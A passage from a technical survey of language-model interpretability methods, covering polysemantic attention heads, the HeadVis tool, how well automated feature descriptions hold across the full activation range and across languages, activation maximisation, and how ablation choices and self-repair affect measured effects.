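The researchers checked one case without using the autoencoder. The top features of head 10.2 included some for copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in numbered image captions, and some for completing web addresses. They wrote a dataset for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 one at a time. On both datasets, ablating head 10.2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

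The 90% estimate could be too high or too low. Ten features are a small share of the thousands in each layer, so a head with one prominent behaviour and several minor ones could be mistaken for a head with a single behaviour. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have missed a common theme in some heads. The count also depends on how strictly they defined a single behaviour. Another eight heads had only one or two features that did not fit, and counting those as single-behaviour heads would lower the estimate to 85%. All ten features of head 5.10 responded to the topic of a passage and made related words more probable, but the topics differed, so the researchers counted the head as polysemantic. Someone else could reasonably call it a topic head with one behaviour.

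The survey gives some support to Olah's view that most induction heads mainly do induction. All of head 6.9's top ten features were induction features. The survey also shows that induction heads can behave differently. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, which looked redundant until Kissane and colleagues noticed that the features of head 5.1 required at least two matching tokens. On random repeated sequences, head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction predicts when one preceding token matched, and more than 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5 already gave it 0.7 with one match, so the two heads would have looked alike in a test that used only long repeats. They then took real passages with longer matches and replaced the second matching token with a random one. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still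 0.43.

### HeadVis and the line-width head

Working out a head's behaviour from ordinary text requires looking at many examples, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for doing this. The paper, from Anthropic, applies the tool to heads from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's language models. For any head, the tool displays passages from a broad dataset with the attention weights marked. It can also break an attention score down into contributions from pairs of learned features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to.

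The public version of the code, Anthropic's *headvis*, samples passages from each tenth of the head's activation range, so users see weak and middling responses as well as the strongest. The lack of these weaker responses was the main gap in the BERT study's top-ten lists. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, have since put results for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models online. They computed all of them on the Pile, a public collection of general text. Some of the models are chat models, and their heads may behave differently in conversation than on general text.

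One of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined already had a label. An earlier study had found that it helps the model to work out the width of the current line, by attending from one line break to the previous one. On the broad dataset they saw it do two other things as well:

- The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit token. The head attends from the three digits back to the "1", for example from "776" to "1" in 1776.
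- The tokeniser also splits long words. The head often attends from a later piece to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers browsed. This is an impression, since they report no count, but anyone with the tool could make the same check on a similar head.

Luger and colleagues put one year after another into a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and the feature contributions had both suggested a simpler rule, that the head links the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. Nothing in the examples had suggested a cut-off, and the paper doesn't explain it. The simpler rule fails for only 13 of the 1,000 years, but those years are recent and probably common in web text, so it may fail on much more than 1.3% of the years in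 the model's input. The test used a single prompt, and the cut-off might be different in another.

### A broader behaviour and an unclear one

Another head had been studied on multiple-choice questions, where it attended to the right answer and copied its letter. In the broad dataset, none of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found it active in sentiment-classification code and in dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the output-value half of the head copied something from the attended position, and the query-key half matched features for "about to state this kind of content" with features for content that the model had marked as relevant. Answer selection therefore looks like one instance of a broader behaviour that helps the model repeat the right item from its context.

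Induction heads can also do more than their label suggests. In a passage of verse, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". No token had repeated, and the feature contributions showed that the head had matched the vowel sounds. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The usual induction score counts only exact repeats, so a survey that relied on it would understate what such heads do.

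The remaining head was harder to interpret at first. The tokens it attended between most were largely places, with some people and sports teams. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is more closely associated with. This suggested that the head might attend less between things that belong together. To test this, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance.

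Luger and colleagues also found support for this idea in the head's weights. They compared the vector that the head computes when it attends from a country with the vectors it computes for cities as possible targets. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. A country's vector had a mean similarity of −0.47 with those of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the head's weights were applied, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17. The head therefore reverses a relationship that the model already represents, which they call same-set suppression.

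When they went back to ordinary text, this account still did not explain much of the head's behaviour. Some examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places from one region with no odd one out. The 98% is roughly a sensitivity for one sentence template, and there is no figure for specificity on ordinary text.

One puzzling example turned out to partly fit the account. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. The account correctly predicts that Zambia should score low, but it does not explain why Ivory Coast scored about three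 times the median. The example also shows that attention patterns can mislead, because a token may carry information unrelated to the word itself.

### Telling several behaviours from one

Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the line-width head has several behaviours. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has only one, though they "aren't fully convinced". They base these judgements on two methods and propose a more direct test, which nobody has yet carried out.

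To look for clusters, Luger and colleagues collected the vectors that a head computes for the pairs of tokens where its output was largest, and plotted them along the few directions in which they vary most. The line-width head's three behaviours formed separate groups, while the answer-selection head's vectors formed one continuous cloud. Such plots are useful because a head may compute nearly the same vectors for inputs that look different to a person. Luger and colleagues treat the plots only as a source of hypotheses. The vectors might separate along directions that don't affect the attention score, or only along directions that the plot leaves out. The choice of text could also create clusters, as the separate corpora did in BERT. A head with one broad behaviour might show gaps if the sample contained only a few kinds of text.

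The other method uses the weights. In the residual stream, the feature for a correct answer is nearly at right angles to features for other kinds of relevant content, so the model represents them as unrelated. After the answer-selection head's key weights act on them, they lie close together. They therefore have similar effects on where the head attends, which is good evidence for a single behaviour. When the researchers repeated the analysis for the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, the nearest features were all about years. These comparisons don't depend on which passages the researchers read, but they are limited to features learned by an auxiliary network, and the researchers started from only a few of them.

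Both methods also consider only one pair of tokens at a time. A head can implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B, like the hypothetical head that ignores nouns when a Python keyword appears. Luger and colleagues point out that their analysis would miss any such rule.

The direct test would be to split the head. For the line-width head, researchers would look for weights that give three new heads one behaviour each, and check that their combined output matches the original's. Each new head would need somewhere harmless to attend when its behaviour did not apply, as head 1.4 attends to the markers at the start and end of a text. A match across a broad sample would be strong evidence that the three behaviours are separable.

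Even so, a successful split would not prove that the behaviours are unrelated, because a single behaviour can also be split. A head that copies any name could in principle be replaced by one head for each name. Luger and colleagues raise a similar concern about existing methods, including the sparse autoencoders of Kissane and colleagues. They say these methods divide a behaviour such as copying, which produces many different outputs, among many learned features when it may be better to think of it as one behaviour. This is another reason for caution about the 90% estimate, which depends on a person deciding which features belong together.

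A head may not be the right thing to split, since the weight subcomponents in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* can extend over several heads in a layer. One head in that paper's four-layer model would normally be called a previous-token head, yet only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. One query subcomponent, active on nearly every token, combines with one key subcomponent to direct attention to recent tokens, and with another to direct attention to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Both combinations act in several heads, so in this model, at least, a head can have more than one behaviour and each behaviour can extend over several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The evidence for the punctuation behaviour is weaker, since it comes from the weights and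 from inspecting attention scores on example prompts.

Polysemantic heads also differ from polysemantic neurons. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write the results of different behaviours in different directions, so later layers can distinguish them from that head alone. When a head does this, a researcher might be able to remove one behaviour and leave the others intact. Luger and colleagues have not established whether the line-width head does this.

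*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels (2026)* objects to sorting heads into named types, partly because heads are polysemantic and partly because a list of types doesn't show how heads are related. A name does less harm when it stands for a testable rule. "Attends from the last three digits of a year to the 1, for years from 1000 to 1986" makes a prediction about every such year in every text, and a single run can refute it, whereas "Selects relevant content" does not yet make predictions of that kind. Luger and colleagues say that with a precise written description of the answer-selection head, they could have a person or another model check it against every example in the dataset and look for exceptions.

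## Describing neurons and features over their full range of activation

Written descriptions are easier to check for neurons and learned features than for attention heads, because the activation of a neuron or feature on each token is a single number. Researchers can rank every token in a large sample by that number and see how well the ranking matches the description. But a model can have millions of features, so language models now write most of the descriptions, usually from a few examples with unusually high activations.

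### How researchers write descriptions

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, outline the standard procedure, which Bills and colleagues proposed for neurons in 2023:

1. Collect passages that activate the component, mainly the top-activating examples, where its activation is highest.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
3. Give the description to another language model, have it predict the component's activation on new text, and compare the predictions with the real values.

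For image models, researchers can also compute an input instead of searching for one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give two reasons for doing so. A search requires running the network on a large image collection, and that collection may lack many of the images that would activate the neuron. The alternative, activation maximisation, looks for the image x* with the highest activation:

x* = arg max a(x), over all possible images x.

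*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that Olah co-wrote, describes how to approximate the input that most activates a neuron. A program starts with an image of random noise, uses derivatives to find small pixel changes that would raise the activation, makes those changes, and repeats. The result is often a fine-grained pattern that people can't interpret, so researchers usually subtract from the activation a penalty for unnatural features, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels.

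### Why the strongest inputs may not be typical

Both methods cover only one end of the activation distribution. If a neuron is active on 5,000 tokens in a sample, the ten with the highest activations are 0.2% of those tokens. The other 99.8% may be similar, but the top ten are not evidence of that.

A computed image can be even less representative. The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in his blog post *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, imagines a neuron that responds perfectly to images of random noise, and points out that the image that activates it most may be a plain grey square.

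To see how this could happen, take images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 is mid-grey. The probability density of an image x is proportional to

exp(−|x|² / 2),

where |x|² is the sum of its squared pixel values. Suppose the neuron's activation rises with this density. The maximum is then at x = 0, where every pixel is grey. But the sum of 10,000 squared values is almost always close to 10,000. The documentation for Stan, a statistical modelling program, notes that it follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. For 10,000 dimensions, this puts nearly all noise images at a distance |x| between 98 and 102, while the grey square is at 0. The square has a higher density than any of them, but there are so many more images at a distance of about 100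 that a random draw practically never lands near the square.

This is a thought experiment, and a neuron that measured contrast would have a different optimum. Huszár concludes that an odd computed image is poor evidence that a neuron detects something other than what its dataset examples suggest. *Feature Visualization* notes that dataset examples also let researchers look at inputs that activate a neuron slightly or negatively, whereas optimisation generally gives one extreme.

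### Specificity and sensitivity in an invented example

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 1,000,000 tokens, of which 1,000 carry a concept such as "a chemical element". A neuron is active on 5,000 tokens, and 800 of these carry the concept. The 100 tokens with the highest activations all carry it.

| | Carries the concept | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
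| Neuron inactive | 200 | 994,800 | 995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the researcher reads only the top 100 tokens, the description "chemical elements" fits all of them. But over all the neuron's activity, the description's specificity is 800 / 5,000 = 16%, and its sensitivity is 800 / 1,000 = 80%. Someone who used the neuron to find mentions of chemical elements would find most of them, but would also get more than five false alarms for every correct one.

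Raising the threshold so that only the top 100 activations count as active would remove the false alarms and bring specificity to 100%, but sensitivity would fall to 100 / 1,000 = 10%. A description is therefore incomplete unless it states the activation level at which it applies.

Papers use conflicting names for these two quantities. Many treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, so they call specificity "precision" and sensitivity "recall". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity, which reverses the two terms. The same neuron could therefore have a recall of 80% in one paper and 16% in another. In medical statistics, "specificity" means the share of cases without a condition that test negative, which would be 99.6% here.

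### Sampling the weaker activations

To estimate specificity, the researcher could sort the 5,000 active tokens by activation strength, divide them into ten groups of 500 and read 20 from each. The share of these 200 tokens that fit the description estimates its specificity, and the share in each group shows at what activation level the description stops fitting. If the groups cover equal ranges of activation instead of equal numbers of tokens, the researcher has to weight each group's share by the number of tokens in the group. Otherwise the strong activations, which are usually rarer, count for too much.

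We can't estimate sensitivity from this sample, because it leaves out the 200 tokens that carry the concept without activating the neuron. A random sample of all the text would include only a few of them. Among 10,000 random tokens, about ten would carry the concept, and the neuron would be inactive on about two of those.

As a compromise, Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. For a rare concept, this mixture can be nearly as misleading as the top examples alone. Suppose a researcher takes 25 tokens from the neuron's top 100 and 25 at random from the whole text. There is an 88% chance that none of the random tokens activates the neuron or carries the concept. Then the description matches the neuron's activity on all 50 tokens, and the sample includes none of the 4,200 active tokens that don't fit it.

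Another option is to write new inputs that fit the description and count how many activate the neuron. Like the 1,000 sentences written for the invented attention head, these inputs can be used to estimate sensitivity, even for a rare concept, but not specificity.

### Which scores detect a wrong description

Researchers have used many scores to combine such evidence into one number. Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 evaluation methods into a common form and compared 18 scores. Each score takes two lists with one entry per input. The first list gives the neuron's activation, and the second gives whether the concept is present. The comparison covers neurons, features and anything else with a single activation value, but not attention heads.

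One example uses six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the pets. The description "animals" has a specificity of 100%, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The description "dogs" has a sensitivity of 100%, because both dogs activate the neuron. "Pets" scores 100% on both measures, so specificity can't distinguish it from "animals" and sensitivity can't distinguish it from "dogs".

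From this, Oikarinen and colleagues derive two tests that a reliable score should pass:

- In the missing labels test, they start from a correct description and delete the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it. The description is now too narrow, so the score should fall.
- In the extra labels test, they add the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. The description is now too broad, so the score should fall again.

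A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The tests used both real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

The invented neuron shows how each change affects a score. The last row uses intersection over union, which is the number of tokens that are both active and labelled divided by the number that are active, labelled or both.

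| Score | Original labels | Half removed | Doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top 100 that fit | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Specificity | 16% | 8% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy (neuron and label agree) | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Intersection over union | 15.4% | 7.8% | 13.0% |

Accuracy barely changes because nearly all tokens are inactive and unlabelled. Oikarinen and colleagues say this imbalance is the main reason scores fail. On simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except specificity passed the extra labels test. Learned features are usually active on far fewer than 10% of tokens, so the choice of score matters more for them.

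Five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 (which combines specificity and sensitivity) and the area under the precision–recall curve (which summarises the trade-off between the two across thresholds). Specificity, sensitivity and accuracy failed when used alone, as did AUC, a common measure of how well a ranking separates two groups. In the extra labels test, correlation fell as it should for 99.9% of real neurons when inputs were sampled evenly, but for only 60% when half the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations.

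The random labels are artificial, but replacing them with real broader categories gave nearly the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues also scored neurons whose correct description is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and checked whether correct descriptions received higher scores than wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for specificity and 0.66 for correlation on top and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, cosine similarity passed both tests but depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

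Inputs generated to test a description have a related weakness. A researcher who generates pictures of dogs knows that those pictures show dogs, but has no labels for dogs in the rest of the dataset. These incomplete labels favour descriptions that are too narrow.

### Features that miss their own concept

For learned features, a low sensitivity score could mean that the description is too broad or that the feature fails to activate on some inputs of the kind it normally responds to. Tian, Tian and Hu separate these possibilities by measuring sensitivity without a description. They collect 15 passages that activate a feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. A language model reads these and writes ten similar passages, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. When they added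 automated descriptions to the prompt, the new passages activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

They applied this to a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Poor sensitivity is therefore uncommon among these features, but a high interpretability score doesn't rule it out. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24.

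The result depends on the new passages being similar to the old ones. To check this, annotators, including one of the researchers, rated passages without knowing where they came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. Only one of the 62 passages that had failed seemed unrelated.

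Larger autoencoders had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays inactive on text about algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature is active instead. A larger autoencoder can have a greater number of narrow features, so absorption may explain some of the decline, though Tian and colleagues did not test this.

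These averages exclude rare features (those with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens) and features that depend on long contexts (those that often stop activating when their examples are shortened). For the autoencoders with a million features, these exclusions removed 79% of the sample. The score also doesn't account for how strongly a feature activates. Because the language model saw mostly examples with strong activations, the score measures how reliably a feature responds to text like those examples and doesn't test weaker activations.

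### The same concept in other languages

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tests automatic descriptions on inputs that differ from the usual examples in a controlled way. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic, and software can convert text from one to the other without losing information. A feature for "political leaders" should therefore respond equally to both versions of a sentence.

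Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B. He selected features that were active on an English sentence and on a reworded Russian translation of it, and whose automatic description named a topic instead of a language or writing style. He then counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
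|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed about 30% of cases in Serbian, averaged over the two alphabets, compared with 7% in English. Two language models had described one feature in layer 40 in terms of Olympic athletes. That feature was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Cyrillic version.

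Part of the gap between English and Serbian comes from how the features were selected, because every feature had already responded to English and Russian versions of the sentence. Karne therefore treats that gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, and the miss rate in layer 53 was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin. But he recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so some of the misses may be features that were active earlier in the sentence. A more general feature may also have been active in place of the missing one.

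A test on ordinary web text would be very unlikely to reveal this weakness. Karne cites estimates that Serbian makes up between 0.2% and 0.27% of web pages. If Serbian made up 0.25% of D, missing 30% of Serbian cases instead of 7% would lower a feature's overall sensitivity by only about 0.06 percentage points. But a developer who used the feature to monitor Serbian conversations would miss 30% of the relevant cases.

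### Different meanings at different activation levels

A single description also fails when a component has several meanings. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) criticised activation maximisation for assuming that each neuron detects only one type of feature. More recent methods for language models drop this assumption. Karne mentions PRISM (2025), which generates several descriptions for each feature, and NeuronScope (2026), which uses several language-model agents to explain polysemantic neurons.

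A neuron's meanings may occur at different activation levels. In the BERT study, for example, the top sentences from one corpus often all activated a neuron more strongly than the top sentences from another. A list of meanings would then need to give the activation range in which each is common.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a way to describe image features that allows for this. They describe a feature by how the mix of natural images changes when the feature's average activation has to be higher than usual. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, and s(x) the feature's activation on it. They look for a new distribution q that meets two requirements:

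- The average of s(x) under q is at least some target m.
- Among all distributions that reach the target, q is the closest to p, as measured by the KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x)).

The formula for q follows from the method of Lagrange multipliers, with one multiplier, β, for the target and another, λ, for the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives

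ln(q(x) / p(x)) + 1 − β · s(x) + λ = 0.

Solving for q(x) and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to one gives

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σ p(x) · exp(β · s(x)).

The distribution q multiplies each image's natural probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the activation the image produces, at a rate set by β. At β = 0, q is the natural distribution, and a higher target requires a larger β.

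It is easy to check that no other distribution does better. For any distribution r with the same average activation as q, substituting the formula gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + KL(q‖p).

Since KL(r‖q) is never negative, r is at least as far from the natural images as q is. One such r consists of all images above an activation cut-off, and a list of top-activating examples approximates it.

### How the formula treats weak and strong activations

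A hypothetical feature shows how describing the full range of activation differs from using a cut-off. The feature has an activation of 0 on 94.9% of natural images, 2 on the 5% that show leaves, and 5 on the 0.1% that show feathers.

| Distribution | Inactive images | Leaves | Feathers | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 94.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| Formula, β = 1 | 64.7% | 25.2% | 10.1% | 1.01 |
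| Formula, β = 1.3 | 41.2% | 29.4% | 29.4% | 2.06 |
| Formula, β = 2 | 3.7% | 10.6% | 85.7% | 4.50 |
| Only activations above 1.9 | 0% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 2.06 |
| Only activations above 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 |

Moving the cut-off from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the apparent meaning from leaves to feathers. With the formula, the mix changes gradually, and someone looking at several values of β would see both meanings. At an average activation of 2.06, the formula's distribution is also closer to natural images, with a KL divergence of 1.85 compared with 2.98 for the cut-off.

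One drawback is that the target applies only to the average, so the formula can meet it by mixing strongly activating images with images that don't activate the feature at all. These inactive images make up 41% of the distribution in the table's third row. The exponential factor also favours the strongest activations as β grows, so a researcher who used only a large β would again be looking at extremes.

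### Experiments on an image model

Reweighting a collection of real images works poorly for large β, because the few images with the highest activations receive almost all the weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore generate new images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. At each step, their method predicts the finished image, computes the feature's activation on it and adjusts the current image to raise that activation. β controls the size of the adjustment.

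They first compared the formula with a cut-off in a two-dimensional toy problem where they could calculate both distributions. At the highest of three targets, the probability of an event differed between the original and new distributions by up to 0.51 for the formula and up to 0.62 for the cut-off. Raising the target slightly changed the formula's distribution about half as much as the cut-off's.

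The main experiment used features learned from DINOv3, an image model from Meta. For 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, Zhou and colleagues generated images with their own method, with a form of activation maximisation called MACO, and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce activating images. They adjusted all three to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a concept. The raters were not told which method had produced the images.

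| Method | Average activation | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| Formula with diffusion | 16.2 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All the raters also wrote short descriptions, which agreed slightly more for the new method than for the other two. The ratings are good evidence that its images are easier to interpret than the other two methods' images. The raters didn't score real top-activating examples, which are easier to obtain, so the ratings don't show that the generated images are better than those. The ratings also don't measure specificity or sensitivity. Four images can share an obvious concept that accounts for only a small part of a feature's activity, as the top 100 tokens did for the invented neuron.

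In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the generator towards both a feature and a fixed text prompt. The images changed completely, increasingly following the prompt, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They take this as a warning against adding outside goals to a visualisation. It also means very different images can activate the same feature about equally strongly, so even a narrow range of activations may include more than one kind of input.

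The method depends on p, which the diffusion model only approximates. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images may hide important unnatural inputs, such as abstract patterns that strongly activate a feature but never occur in photographs. Generating the images also takes more time and memory than activation maximisation, so repeating it for many features at several values of β requires a lot of computation.

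## Being active on an input and mattering to the output

The domain of a component's mechanism is the set of inputs on which ablating the component changes the network's output, so even a perfect description of when the component is active would not determine the domain. A component can be strongly active on inputs where later computation does not use its output. Ablating a component that contributes to a prediction can also have almost no effect, because other parts of the network compensate for the loss.

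### Strong activity without an effect

In the four-layer model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the weight subcomponents that compute attention queries is strongly active on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains". But it usually affects the output only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". For example, it matters in "there is a problem" but generally doesn't in "she is late".

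A query has no effect on attention without a matching key. The subcomponent's contribution to the attention score from position i to position j is roughly

query activation at i × match strength × key activation at j,

where the match strength is fixed by the weights and the distance between the two positions. This query subcomponent matches two key subcomponents strongly, one active on "it" and the other mainly on "there". In "she is late", both are close to zero, so the product is small however active the query is.

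This component is active on linking verbs in general but matters on only some of them. "Linking verbs after 'it' or 'there'" roughly describes those cases, but not exactly, because a verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for the pattern is a set of example prompts, and the researchers mention exceptions.

### Backup behaviour

Researchers first noticed the opposite mismatch in the John and Mary sentences. When they ablated heads that copy the right name, other heads changed their output and restored part of the prediction. Copy suppression explains some of this. With the copying heads gone, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the name regains some of its lost probability.

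McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated a whole attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which might be expected to produce such backups because it switches off random parts of the network during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation after ablating single heads on ordinary text. They compared two quantities, both measured on the logit of the correct next token, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to this logit, without passing through later components. The ablation effect is the change in the logit when they replace the head's output and run the rest of the model. Their measure of compensation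 is

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and its replacement adds about zero. The direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and an ablation study would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Rushing and Nanda measured this for every head of Pythia-1B, an open language model, on a million tokens of the Pile. Many heads showed self-repair, including some in the last layer. Many heads in the later layers of several other models did too, when measured only on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On average the compensation was partial, but it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. For some heads,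 the direct effect and the ablation effect had no clear correlation, so no fixed correction could convert one into the other.

Part of the compensation comes from a step that researchers often ignore. Before computing its logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The new factor S′ is then smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except this step,

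change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. At a ratio of 1.04, the logit would rise by 0.08. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They attribute another part to small sets of neurons, which differ between prompts and normally cancel some of what earlier components write.

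Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may refine a prediction layer by layer, with later layers doing more when earlier ones have done less. Compensation for a missing head would then be a by-product of ordinary processing and need no special backup system, so "repair" may be the wrong word for it.

Backup components also affect the definition of a domain. If either of two heads is enough to produce a prediction, ablating only one has no effect, so the input falls outside both heads' domains, even though ablating both destroys the prediction. A domain measured by single ablations is therefore the set of inputs on which the component matters while the rest of the network is intact.

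### Where the replacement values come from

An ablation experiment uses two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the values that replace the component's output. The second distribution matters both for mean ablation, which McDougall and colleagues used to study copy suppression, and for resample ablation, which inserts the component's output from a randomly chosen text.

Suppose a hypothetical component outputs 11 after a plural subject and 9 after a singular one. A later layer subtracts 10 and doubles the result to get d, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If these are the only possible next words, the probability of "are" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). The intact network gives the right verb a probability of 88% in both cases, with a loss of 0.13.

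| Replacement | Value inserted | Rise in loss, plural subject | Rise in loss, singular subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 19.87 | −0.13 |
| Mean, half the subjects plural | 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Resampled, half plural | 11 or 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean, 90% plural | 10.8 | 0.06 | 1.66 |
| Resampled, 90% plural | usually 11 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

Every row uses the same component and sentences. Zero ablation has a huge effect on plural sentences because the later layer is set up for a value near 10, which has nothing to do with grammar. On singular sentences, it pushes d even further towards "is" and improves the prediction. Mean ablation removes the information about number, which leaves neither verb form with an advantage. Resample ablation has a larger average effect than mean ablation because it sometimes inserts false information, and the loss penalises a confident mistake more than an uncertain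 prediction. If every replacement came from a plural sentence, both mean and resample ablation would show no effect on plural sentences.

With a threshold of 0.5, plural sentences are in the component's domain if half the replacement text is plural, but not if 90% of it is. Mean ablation can also produce an effect where a component is inactive. A feature with an activation of 10 on 5% of tokens and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.5, so mean ablation raises its activation from zero to 0.5 on the other 95%.

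Rushing and Nanda found that the choice of replacement matters in a real model. They ablated one head of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The scaling factor shrank on 100% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with zeros, 98.75% with means and 90.66% with resampled values. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Only the scaling step could have caused this, because no attention or neuron layer comes after that head.

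### Learning coefficients on chosen data

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that may be very different from the original. One can instead change the component's weights slightly and measure how quickly the loss rises on a chosen kind of text. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use this to measure how much of a component's complexity that kind of text requires, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*.

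Let q′ be a distribution of text, such as computer code. Keep all the weights outside the component at their trained values. Let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby settings of the component's own weights for which the loss on q′ is within ε of its trained value. The refined local learning coefficient is

λ = −log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero.

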